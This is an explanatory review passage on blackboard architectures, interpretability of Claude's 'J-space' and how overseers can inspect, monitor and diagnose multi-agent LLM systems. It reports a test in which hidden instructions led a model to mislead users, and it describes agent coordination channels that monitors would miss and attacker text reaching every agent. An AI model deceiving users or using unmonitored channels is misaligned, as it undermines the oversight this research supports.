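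In a second test, where the instructions contained a hidden order to mislead users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. The vectors therefore explain the effect of training less well than in the first test.

### Objections and replies

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that the company invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, before publication. Anthropic's report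 was still changing at the time, partly in response to their queries, so the published version already reflects some of that exchange.

Gurnee and colleagues concede several differences from the theory. They found no clearly separate modules outside the workspace. The theory also relies on loops to sustain a broadcast in the brain, and a transformer has none within a single pass through its layers. They argue that a deep stack of layers can serve the same function as a loop for a limited number of steps. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, likewise concludes that the results don't settle the question.

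A more serious objection for an overseer is that the method partly builds in its own result. Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on the words the model produces, so editing them should be expected to change those words. They accept this for verbal reports, but reply that the lens was not designed to find intermediate steps such as "spider", and that concepts they had identified without the lens also acted mainly through their J-space parts. This makes a circular result less likely, but it doesn't show that the J-space contains all the important reasoning, and they do not claim that it does.

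The readouts are also hard to interpret as statements. The lens can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". A newer variant covers about 12,700 whole words, including "blackmail", but sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the final answer too early. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. After the model read only the word "shark", the readout also contained "whale" and "submarine", so a word in the list need not refer to anything in the text.

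Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers, who studied models whose weights the company does not publish. They have released their code and a version of the lens for open models, so others can test whether those models have the same structure.

### How far the comparison with a blackboard holds

Like a blackboard system, a transformer has a common store, which is called the residual stream. Its layers don't call one another, and one layer's output reaches the others only through the stream. A transformer therefore follows the rule that modules communicate only through the shared store more closely than Hearsay-II, whose word verifier searched another module's private store. A layer's internal calculations are private and temporary, but anything it carries over to the next token is derived from the stream.

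Some contents of the stream also reach many components at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP blocks in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads copies J-space contents from one position to another. Switching off the 1% of heads that do this most cut how often the model could report a concept planted in its stream from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

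The September 1976 version of Hearsay-II added hypotheses to its blackboard and never deleted old ones, much as transformer layers only add to the residual stream. But Hearsay-II kept each hypothesis separate and linked it to its evidence. An engineer can record what each transformer layer adds to the stream, which shows where a contribution came from but not what it means.

The model also handles rival interpretations differently from Hearsay-II. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a mixture of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a depth of about 38 the state matched one country or the other almost completely. Hearsay-II would have kept both interpretations, and an observer could have looked up the rejected one.

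The residual stream differs most clearly from a blackboard in that nobody defines what its directions mean. Hearsay-II's designers declared what each level contained, and even HARPY, a single network, had a labelled sound at every node. The J-lens provides labels for a small part of the residual stream after training, but someone then has to test by experiment whether the model uses a direction as its label suggests.

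A transformer also has no separate scheduler. Its layers run in the same order for every token, whether or not their output is useful. Attention weights select which positions a head reads from, but there is no queue of proposed actions for an overseer to inspect or hold back. To intervene, the overseer has to stop the calculation between two layers and edit the stream, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

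The layers of a transformer are also trained together, so each adapts to what the others write. A layer from another model would write in directions that the rest had not learned to read. The Hearsay-II team, by contrast, could replace nearly all of its system's knowledge sources in 1976 and keep the blackboard, because new modules could follow the same format for hypotheses. Retraining a transformer can also move a concept to a different direction, so an overseer would have to recalculate the J-lens and repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

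## Language-model agents that work through a blackboard

Since 2025, several research groups have organised language-model agents around a blackboard. Each knowledge source is a language model with its own instructions, and in some systems a language model also does the scheduling. The agents can exchange ordinary text, unlike the layers of a transformer, which exchange numbers, so a person can read their messages without special tools. It is less clear how much the blackboard contributes to the results.

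### LbMAS: every agent reads the whole board

LbMAS answers questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, present it as the first blackboard system whose agents are language models. Five of its agents have permanent roles:

- The planner suggests how to solve the question and breaks a difficult one into smaller tasks.
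- The critic points out errors and makes the agents responsible reconsider.
- The conflict-resolver looks for contradictory messages and names the agents that wrote them.
- The cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages.
- The decider judges whether the board holds enough for an answer and, if so, gives it.

For each question, a language model also invents several experts and writes a short description of each one's expertise. The program picks one of two models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B, at random to play each agent. The work then proceeds in rounds:

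1. The control unit, another language model, reads the question, the blackboard and the descriptions of the agents, and chooses which agents should act.
2. Each chosen agent receives the whole blackboard as its prompt and writes a message.
3. The program adds the message to the blackboard before the next agent acts, so agents later in the round can respond to it.
4. The control unit chooses again. The rounds end when the decider gives an answer, or after the fourth round.

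Han and Zhang tried two ways of choosing the final answer. Either the decider supplies it, or every agent proposes an answer and the program picks the one most similar to the rest. If three agents propose 12 and two propose 15, each 12 matches two other proposals and each 15 matches only one, so the program returns 12. The two methods scored almost the same.

The agents keep no memory of their own between turns, because Han and Zhang expected the blackboard to replace it. They therefore have much less private state than most of Hearsay-II's knowledge sources had. But the board also has private areas, where agents that contradict each other can argue before each writes a revised message in public. A person who read only the public area would miss these arguments. The cleaner also deletes messages, so anyone tracing an error in LbMAS would need a separate log of them, whereas Hearsay-II's final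 version kept its abandoned guesses.

### LbMAS's scores and costs

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions. The table shows the average score and the scores on two of the hardest sets, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 500 competition problems from MATH. MultiPersona, Exchange-of-Thought and ChatEval are multi-agent systems with fixed rules for who talks to whom.

| System | Average of six sets | GPQA-Diamond | MATH | Tokens used on MATH |
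|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama model, reasoning step by step | 74.6% | 35.4% | 62.2% | Not reported |
| One Qwen model, reasoning step by step | 80.1% | 44.9% | 76.4% | Not reported |
| MultiPersona | 77.0% | 44.4% | 65.8% | 2.2 million |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 72.4% | 37.9% | 60.4% | 8.3 million |
| ChatEval | 80.6% | 51.3% | 70.2% | 5.5 million |
| LbMAS | 81.7% | 54.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 million |

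Han and Zhang report that LbMAS beats step-by-step reasoning by 4.33 points, but they compare it with the average of the two single models. Its lead over Qwen alone is 1.6 points, and Qwen alone did better on MATH. Part of the reason is that some of the agents used Llama, the weaker model at mathematics. LbMAS scored 78.6% on MATH when every agent used Qwen, 2.2 points more than a single Qwen model, but 58.4% when every agent used Llama, 3.8 points less than a single Llama model.

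A lead of one or two points on a single test set may be chance, so it is weak evidence that one system is better than another. In another test, Han and Zhang raised the limit on rounds from six to eight, and LbMAS's score on MATH rose from 71.6% to 74.8%, even though the average number of rounds it used hardly changed, from 3.34 to 3.35.

Higher agreement among the agents did not always mean higher accuracy either. All of them agreed on 53% of the GPQA questions but only 29% of the MATH problems, although LbMAS got many more of the MATH problems right.

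LbMAS used about 9,400 tokens per problem, the second-fewest of the seven multi-agent systems compared. But the totals for three of the others include a one-off search, using training examples, for a good way to organise their agents. For answering alone, two of these, AFlow and GPTSwarm, used 2.1 and 3.0 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for LbMAS. They could therefore use fewer tokens overall for someone with many similar questions.

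The control unit saved tokens without improving accuracy. When Han and Zhang removed it and let each agent decide whether to respond, scores on three sets changed by about half a point or less, but LbMAS used roughly three to four and a half times as many tokens. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, scheduling reduced the error rate as well as the processing time.

### Volunteers for posted requests

Data analysts often have to find the right files before they can answer a question. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose central idea is to let agents make their own decisions, using a blackboard to organise the search.

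A language model first sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets a file agent, which looks at samples, such as the first 20 rows of a table, and works out how to load and clean the data. Another helper searches the web. The main agent then has up to ten actions to write a program that answers the question. It can plan, reason, run code, ask for help or submit its answer.

To ask for help, the main agent posts a request without naming a recipient. Each file agent reads it and fills in a form with a true-or-false field called "can_help", a reason, code for loading the data, an explanation of the columns and a sample. In one example, three of eight helpers volunteered, and their replies together covered all the files the main agent needed. If nobody volunteers, the main agent can reword the request or search the files itself.

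The helpers post their replies on a separate board that only the main agent can read. Salemi and colleagues did this to keep the helpers from influencing one another, but it also prevents them from building on one another's work or combining partial results, as Hearsay-II did when it merged two phrases. The system would not meet Corkill's stricter definition of a blackboard system, because its helpers do not interact closely and it has no separate scheduler.

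Salemi and colleagues compared their blackboard system with two others. In the first, the main agent calls the same helpers by name. The second retrieves five files by similarity and gives them to the main agent. The scores below are averages over three sets of tasks.

| Model | Five retrieved files | Helpers called by name | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
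| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The blackboard version did best with every model, by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. Salemi and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 13% to 57%. The 57% comes from the weakest model, which still failed more than 90% of the tasks.

They also say that the blackboard's advantage grows with the number of files, and report a 211% improvement on astronomy questions, where the agents had 1,556 files to search. But the scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.47% to 17.95%, a 112% improvement. The astronomy set has only 12 questions, so the gain is about one more correct answer.

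### Reading the helpers' replies

The form makes the helpers' replies easy to compare, but an overseer should not assume that the stated reason led to the choice. The prompt lists "can_help" before "reason", and a language model writes its output in order. A helper that follows this order answers yes or no before it writes the reason, so the written reason cannot have affected the answer. In BB1, by contrast, the scheduler used the stored reasons to calculate its ratings. Some models reason before they begin the form, but the board shows neither that reasoning nor the full notes that each file agent made when it first studied its files.

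A clearly worded reply can also be wrong. One question asked for the age of the patient with the lowest "APP-Z score". The search agent replied in detail that no column contained this score and that the main agent would have to calculate it from protein measurements. But the program that produced the right answer, 60, used an APP-Z score from one of the files. A person could have understood every sentence of the reply without noticing the error. The main agent's prompt also includes an instruction to read replies carefully and "trust them".

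### ARIADNE: structured boards and a calculated choice

ARIADNE writes programs for programming contests and keeps more of the classical structure. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, divide its blackboard into four parts:

- The problem model lists the limits on the input, the required output, the properties that any solution must have and the edge cases to check.
- The strategy board holds rival algorithms, each with the conditions under which it applies, its likely time and memory use, its risks and a priority weight.
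- The test board holds test inputs, including those that made earlier drafts fail.
- The repair board holds proposed changes to the code, with the failure each one addresses and the other changes it conflicts with.

Five agents propose strategies, write code, write tests, score drafts and repair them. Each reads and writes assigned parts of the blackboard. The problem model stays fixed after the start so that later agents cannot gradually distort it. It is a good thing for an overseer to check early, because a misreading of the problem would affect all later work. Wei and colleagues list a way to correct such misreadings as future work.

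A formula decides which draft the agents work on next. The program treats the drafts as branches of a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have done well but also returns to neglected ones. When the program tests a draft, it calculates a reward that gives 60% of the weight to correctness, 20% to speed and 20% to code quality. It then scores each branch:

score = average reward + C × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

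N is the number of visits to the parent draft, n is the number of visits to this branch, and C sets how strongly the program favours less-visited branches. If N is 10 and C is 1.4, the value that Wei and colleagues recommend, a branch with an average reward of 0.60 after seven visits scores 1.42, and one with an average of 0.45 after two visits scores 1.98. The program picks between them at random, with odds that depend on the scores. At the recommended settings, it would pick the less-visited branch about 69% of the time. An overseer who has the rewards and visit counts can calculate these odds but can't predict which branch the program will pick.

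Wei and colleagues say that a failing input found in one branch can help agents in other branches, but their published pseudocode does not make clear how. It appears to give each draft its own copy of the blackboard, which the draft's descendants inherit.

The table shows the share of problems that ARIADNE solved on the first attempt with GPT-4o. CodeSim, the strongest competitor, also uses several agents but has fixed stages. In the "greedy" version of ARIADNE, the program always takes the step that currently looks best and never goes back.

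| Problem set | CodeSim | ARIADNE, greedy | ARIADNE, full search | ARIADNE's tokens relative to CodeSim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 18.0% | 34.7% | 41.3% | 2.5 times |
| CodeContests | 26.1% | 36.4% | 46.7% | 1.9 times |
| CodeContests+ | 14.5% | 20.0% | 27.3% | 2.1 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.8% | 14.5% | 20.9% | 2.0 times |

The full search's solve rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the greedy version's. Both had the same agents, blackboard and budget, so this is good evidence that the rule for choosing the next step matters.

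The token figures need checking because seven of the eight totals that Wei and colleagues report end in four consecutive digits, as in 5,012,345 and 4,345,678, which real counts would very rarely do. Wei and colleagues also chose their search settings on CodeContests, one of their test sets. This can explain only a little of ARIADNE's lead, because the chosen settings scored 2.4 points more than the defaults on that set, with a different model.

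### How much of the gain comes from the blackboard

None of these experiments shows how much the blackboard itself contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same agents with the same number of tokens but without a shared store, for example by giving each agent its own memory and letting it message the others. Han and Zhang list a comparison between a shared store and separate memories as future work.

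The data-science experiment comes closest to a fair test because both versions use the same helpers, but the blackboard version cost 1.8 times as much per question. The main agent had the same number of actions in each version, but one request on the blackboard reaches every helper, while a call by name reaches only one. The blackboard version's gain may therefore come from asking more helpers. Salemi and colleagues found that the blackboard system also did better when the main agent had more actions, so extra work helps. A fairer test would let the main agent call every helper by name in a single action. If that version did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra calls and not from letting helpers volunteer.

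ARIADNE's lead over CodeSim is too large to dismiss, but the two systems differ in their agents, tests, repairs and search method as well as in the blackboard. ARIADNE also used about twice as many tokens, if the published totals are right. Wei and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing tokens per solved problem, and on that measure ARIADNE used only 6% to 14% more. That comparison doesn't show how many more problems CodeSim would have solved with twice as many tokens.

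It would be useful to compare LbMAS with one model that answers each question several times, reasoning step by step, and then takes a vote. Han and Zhang included a vote among several answers, but it scored only 36% on MATH, far below a single step-by-step answer from either model. This suggests that the answers in the vote were produced without step-by-step reasoning, which makes it a poor test of what extra model calls can achieve.

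Two smaller effects concern the contents of the board. When the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, LbMAS's scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on three sets, which could be due to chance. Salemi and colleagues found that their system generally did better when they divided the files among more agents, but this benefit comes from specialisation and would not require a blackboard.

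### The classical parts and their replacements

| Part | Hearsay-II | LbMAS | Data-science system | ARIADNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Hypotheses in one format | Free text | Free-text requests, replies on a form | Records with set fields |
| Levels | From sound segments to phrases | None | None | Four boards for different kinds of content |
| What decides whether a module can contribute | The module's condition | The control unit's judgement | Each helper's judgement | The list of actions possible for a draft |
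| Order of work | Calculated priority | The control unit's judgement | The main agent's judgement | Calculated score and a random draw |
| Ratings | 0 to 100 on each hypothesis | None | None | Weights on strategies, rewards on drafts |
| Links to evidence | From each hypothesis to its support | None | From each reply to its request | From each repair to the failure it addresses |

Tianpan.co criticizes most modern agent teams for rebuilding only one of the three main components of the classical design. ARIADNE is an exception. The criticism fits the data-science system better, and LbMAS lies in between.

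Free text lets designers add an agent without first agreeing on a format, but ordinary code can do less with free text than with structured entries. Hearsay-II could detect rival words from their time spans, but LbMAS needs a language model to notice that two messages contradict each other, and the model may miss it. The messages have no ratings, so a wrong one looks much like a right one. The critic can object, but its objection is only another message, which the next agent may reject.

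A model's judgement is also harder to examine than a calculated priority. An overseer can see everything the control unit read (the board and a list of descriptions), but not how much weight it gave each message. The models in LbMAS choose their words partly at random, so the control unit may pick different agents when it reads the same board twice. To find out whether a message affected the choice, an overseer would have to run the control unit many times with and without the message and compare how often it picked each agent.

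A corrected message, on the other hand, reaches the next agent at once, because every agent in LbMAS reads the whole board before it writes. But as in the final version of Hearsay-II, an edit does not correct what agents have already built on the error. Earlier messages that repeat the error stay on the board until somebody deletes them, and without links between messages, an overseer has to find them by reading. Because every agent reads the whole board, an attacker's text can also reach all of them.

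### A blackboard that nobody planned

Some software teams now use shared boards to coordinate coding agents. In *An Accidental Blackboard* (2026), Giles Edwards-Alexander of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes how his colleagues' agents began to use one that nobody had designed. Ten engineers in Barcelona spent four days building a practice version of the system airlines use to reorganise flights, crews and passengers when something goes wrong. They directed many agents, all working in one code repository.

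The engineers had told the agents to write plans linked to numbered sections of the specification and store them in the repository. Builds kept failing because so many agents were changing the code, so the engineers also told the agents to constantly save their work to the shared copy and fetch everyone else's. This shared the plans along with the code, so each agent could now see what the others were doing.

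One agent was writing an evaluator, which checks whether a proposed recovery plan breaks any rules. Another was writing the search for recovery plans, which depended on the evaluator. When an agent marked a line of its work plan as in progress, the other left that work alone. When the first agent finished, the second could see that it was free to continue and could read notes on how the evaluator worked. The engineers noticed this and then used it deliberately, telling one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that another was building and to connect it when it arrived. The agent did so.

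Edwards-Alexander says the team traced the behaviour to a single prompt, but he is not convinced he could reliably reproduce it. The arrangement also depended on the agents sharing their work often. Their constant updates overloaded the system that builds and tests the code, so the team told them to share only larger, finished pieces. The agents could then no longer follow one another's progress continuously. He recommends a separate channel for coordination.

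The plans were readable, and the agents' behaviour suggests that the plans also influenced their actions, although Edwards-Alexander does not report anyone altering a line to test this. Two ordinary instructions were enough to create a channel between the agents. An overseer who monitored only the channels that the engineers had designed would have missed it.

### Vercel Board and task leases

The web-hosting company Vercel launched Vercel Board in November 2026. Le Fil IA's *Vercel lance un tableau expérimental pour coordonner les tâches* (2026), an automated French summary of an InfoQ report, describes it as an experimental messaging tool for developers and coding agents. Agents from different makers, including Claude Code and Codex, can use the same board.

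Each task is a thread. An agent claims it, posts updates and then marks it as finished or failed. If two agents try to claim the same task, one of them gets an error. A claim is a lease that lasts at most five minutes unless the agent renews it. If an agent claims a task at 10:00 and crashes at 10:02, the task returns to the queue by 10:05. In a plan file like the ones at Thoughtworks, a task could stay marked "in progress" indefinitely after a crash.

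Tasks can also depend on one another, so that a review waits until the correction is finished. Programs called watchers run when someone replies or changes a label, much as a classical knowledge source responds to a change on the blackboard. The board manages who is doing what, but nothing in Le Fil IA's description suggests that it rates the quality of the work or ranks waiting tasks by their likely value.

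An overseer can use permissions to control who may read, write to or administer each channel. These permissions have two weaknesses. Agents give a name when they post, but they act with the credentials of their operator or project, so the name may not prove which agent wrote an entry. Vercel's permissions also don't apply in the outside services that teams can connect to the board. If a team links a private Slack channel to an open channel on the board, everyone in its Vercel team can read the private messages.

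## Finding the cause of a failure from the record

A saved record can contain every message in a failed run and still leave a reader unsure which one caused the failure. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts tried to automate the search for the cause in a network of blackboard systems, using a model of how those systems should behave. In 2025, another group gave language models the logs of failed agent teams and asked which agent had made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Both groups had human-readable records, but only the first had a model of correct behaviour to compare them with.

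### Nodes that share partial results

*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes a testbed that simulates a network of computers tracking vehicles by their sound. Each computer, or node, is a complete Hearsay-II system with its own blackboard and with knowledge of vehicles instead of speech. The blackboard is organized into signals, groups of related signals, vehicles and patterns of vehicles, in that order. Each of these four has one level for single locations and another for tracks, which join locations over time.

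An acoustic sensor covers a limited area and makes errors, so a node that used only one sensor could miss a vehicle or report one that was not there. Sending all the raw data to every node would take too much communication. The nodes therefore exchange tentative conclusions as hypotheses and goals. A goal is an intention to create or extend a hypothesis, such as a track that should continue into the next area. A node can send this goal to its neighbour, which replies with any hypothesis that fits. The receiving node accepts only entries from the areas and levels it is set to watch, and it can lower their ratings if it has little confidence in the sender.

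One node's mistake can slow another node down. Lesser and an earlier group of colleagues had seen this in a pilot experiment, in which three Hearsay-II speech systems each heard a different part of a sentence and exchanged only phrases. The network still performed well when half the messages were lost. But a node with noisy data often produced a wrong phrase quickly and sent it to the others, which took much longer to find the right answer because they spent time on that phrase. The nodes with good data were working normally, so an observer who examined only a slow node would have missed the source of the delay.

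Lesser and Corkill gave the testbed a hidden "consistency blackboard", which holds the interpretation that perfect knowledge would produce at every level. The trace program uses it to mark whether each action's inputs and outputs are correct. A researcher can then scan the trace for the point where a false hypothesis first appeared. This works because the researchers generate the sensor data and so know the right answer, but a network tracking real vehicles would have no such blackboard.

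### A model of how the system should work

Eva Hudlicka and Victor Lesser designed a program that diagnoses failures without being given the right answer. It first checks for signs of trouble, such as highly rated goals that stay unmet or results that contradict each other. A sign can have a threshold, so that a node might, for example, start a diagnosis only when more than 50% of its incoming messages are rejected.

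Hudlicka and Lesser (1984), in *Design of a Knowledge-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System*, considered two ways to trace a symptom to its cause. A program can search a catalogue of known faults quickly, but developers can rarely complete one, and the number of entries grows rapidly if several faults can occur together. Hudlicka and Lesser chose the second way, a model of correct behaviour, which can expose a fault that nobody has seen before. This method is slower because the program has to repeat the whole search even for a familiar fault.

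The model is a graph of states that the system should pass through, with arrows from cause to effect. Normally, a lower-level hypothesis leads to a goal, the goal causes an action to be queued, the action runs, and a higher-level hypothesis appears. If a state has several possible causes, the model specifies whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. A single arrow can stand for a more detailed sequence stored elsewhere in the model.

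To diagnose a missing result, the program works backwards until it finds a state that the system did reach. The failure must lie between that state and the next one, so the program searches the more detailed sequence between them in the same way. It stops at a state that the model does not break down any further, such as the setting of a parameter, and reports it as the fault.

In one example, node 1 sends node 2 a goal to continue a track. Node 2 returns the missing piece, but node 1 never adds it to its blackboard. The program finds that node 1 sent the goal but did not insert the reply. It then checks the detailed steps for receiving messages and finds that the reply fell outside the area node 1 had been set to accept.

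Hudlicka and Lesser point out that this diagnosis may be wrong, because the accepted area may be correct and the goal mistaken. In that case, node 1 should never have sent the goal. The program has found two conflicting settings, but it needs more information, such as which node can sense the area, to decide which is wrong. They also acknowledge that the system cannot store everything a diagnosis might need, so the program must infer some values from others.

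### Tracing a missing track backwards

A longer example, from Hudlicka and Lesser's second 1984 report, *Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, resembles the distraction in the speech experiment. A vehicle passes through eight locations, and sensor A detects it at all of them. Sensor B also covers the last four. The designers trust sensor B more than sensor A, so the system gives sensor B's data more weight there. But sensor B is broken and reports only noise.

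The system builds a track through locations 1 to 4. The action that would extend it to location 5 depends on sensor A's data, which has a low rating. Actions based on sensor B's noise have high ratings, so they keep running first. The goal of reaching location 5 remains unmet for so long that the program starts a diagnosis.

| State the program checks | Reached? | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
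| The goal of reaching location 5 is met | No | Looks for a track that would meet it |
| A track through locations 1–5 exists | No | Looks for a shorter track |
| A track through locations 1–4 exists | Yes | Opens the detailed sequence for extending a track |
| The action that extends the track is on the queue | Yes | Checks whether the action ran |
| The action ran | No | Opens the detailed sequence for running an action |
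| The action has the highest rating on the queue | No | Compares it with the action that does |

The program then works out why one action has a lower rating than the other. An action's rating depends partly on the rating of its data, so the program traces the data back from vehicle locations to groups and then to signals. A signal's rating depends on its strength and on the weight of the sensor. Sensor A has a lower weight than sensor B, and nothing in the model explains a sensor's weight, so the program reports sensor A's weight as one fault.

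The program still has to determine how strong the real signal was. The system has no record of this, and sensor A detected a weak signal where sensor B detected none. The program therefore compares both sensors with a model of a working sensor, whose readings should fit together over time. Sensor A's readings form a single track, but sensor B's never fit together for more than two locations, so the program concludes that sensor B is broken.

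This diagnosis identifies two causes and explains how they combined, and a person could have checked every step. However, Hudlicka and Lesser had implemented only the basic model and its way of passing values between states. They were still building the part that compares two actions, so the second half of the example describes a design rather than a completed run. Neither of their 1984 reports measures how often the program finds the right cause. By 1987, according to the abstract of *Modeling and Diagnosing Problem-Solving System Behavior*, the diagnosis module could look for both unsuitable settings and faulty hardware.

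The model described what the system should do but not why, so the program could not check assumptions about the world, such as a vehicle's maximum acceleration.

### Labelling the failures of agent teams

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The teams tried to answer questions that often required searching the web or reading files. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team for that one question, and the logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

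Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. When a run contains several such mistakes, they treat the earliest as the cause. The definition doesn't specify how far the later steps may adjust. If other agents can also correct their own mistakes, almost any early mistake counts as decisive.

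Three experts applied the idea by reading the logs. Each labelled a third of them, naming the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

Unlike the definition, their guidelines have the expert first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent. Suppose a search agent copies a date wrongly at step 2 and a coding agent uses the wrong formula at step 6, and correcting either mistake might rescue the run. Under the definition, the label would be step 2, but an expert who considered the formula more serious would choose step 6. Experts must also name an agent even when none has made an obvious mistake, so some labels may be forced choices.

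### Three ways to ask a language model

The researchers then tested whether a language model could reproduce the experts' labels. They tried three methods:

- All-at-once gives the model the complete log and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step adds one step at a time and stops when the model says that the latest step contains an error.
- Binary search asks which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half in the same way until one step remains.

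The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it did not know the right answer to the team's question.

| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

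A model given the whole log was best at naming the agent, probably because it could compare all the agents' work, but worst at finding the step. On the short logs, all three methods found the step less often than a random guess would. The step-by-step method also fell below chance at naming the agent on these logs, although Zhang and colleagues say that every method beat chance at that task. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 steps or more, all the methods almost always failed to find the step.

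Using all-at-once to identify the agent at fault and then examining only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on Magentic-One slightly, to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as all-at-once alone.

The methods are more useful for narrower purposes. All-at-once came within five steps of the experts' choice in 43% of the Magentic-One runs, which could save a person some reading in a long log. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve first, even though individual diagnoses were often wrong.

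### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better. In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported that its method, using Anthropic's Opus 5 without access to the right answers, identified the agent responsible in 71.2% of the assembled teams' runs and the step in 55.2%. Much of this improvement comes from the model rather than the new method. With Opus 5, the old step-by-step method found the step in 42.4% of the same runs, compared with 15% for GPT-4o without the right answer and 26% with it.

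On Magentic-One, the new method identified the right agent in 63.8% of runs and the right step in 29.3%. That is 17 of 58 runs for the step, only two more than the step-by-step method found with the same model. CHIEF, a competing method, also identified the right step in 29.3% of runs, but it identified the right agent in 72.4%.

The gap between accuracy in finding the agent and accuracy in finding the step has narrowed on short logs but not on long ones. Among methods that weren't given the tasks' correct answers, the best 2025 results for agent and step were about 35 points apart on the assembled teams and 45 points apart on Magentic-One. By August 2026 these gaps were 16 and 43 points. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claimed the best step accuracy yet on both parts of Who&When, though the step was still much harder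 to find than the agent. *ASCon* (2026), which trains a model specifically for the task, reports 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step, but these figures can't be compared with those for Who&When because its main test uses different failures.

Failures seem to be harder to trace when agents work in teams. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 agent-team runs from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, and leaves out that dataset's single-agent runs because existing methods already diagnose nearly all of them correctly.

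Even a high score can be misleading. If experts had placed the decisive error at the first step in 40% of runs, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 40% without reading the record. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the label as the main distortion in these tests, so it reports how much a method improves on guessing from position. It also cites studies arguing that asking for a single decisive step often makes no sense, and others showing that access to the full record can change the result.

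### Kinds of failure

People may find it easier to agree on what kind of failure occurred than on which step caused it. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 kinds. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they developed the list from 150 runs and that their expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

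κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 94% of the time, kappa is 0.44 / 0.5, or 0.88. This is high, but agreement depends on the question being judged. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 when judging whether agents had properly established the facts they were sharing.

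The 14 kinds fall into three categories. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which describes an analysis of more than 200 runs. The examples come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | An agent repeats finished steps or loses track of earlier messages |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information or ignores another's input |
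| Checking the result | 21.3% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong answer |

Cemri and colleagues later extended their collection to more than 1,600 runs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the full set, so the experts' high agreement does not show how accurate those labels are. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models gave different explanations for the same failures, but they saw only the team's final response and the right answer. They might have agreed more if they had read the whole record.

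Asking which agent was responsible can hide a fault in the system's design. If an agent loses track of earlier messages, Who&When might label that agent as responsible, while Cemri and colleagues' categories would classify the failure as one of system design. A developer who followed the first label might rewrite the agent's instructions even if the program had failed to give it the messages.

Some failures also leave little evidence in the record. Cemri and colleagues studied teams that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents with private state and adds failures that have no counterpart in the earlier list, such as when an agent has an ability that the rest of the team never discovers. If nobody knows to ask for that ability, the shared record may contain no message about it.

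### What replaces the model

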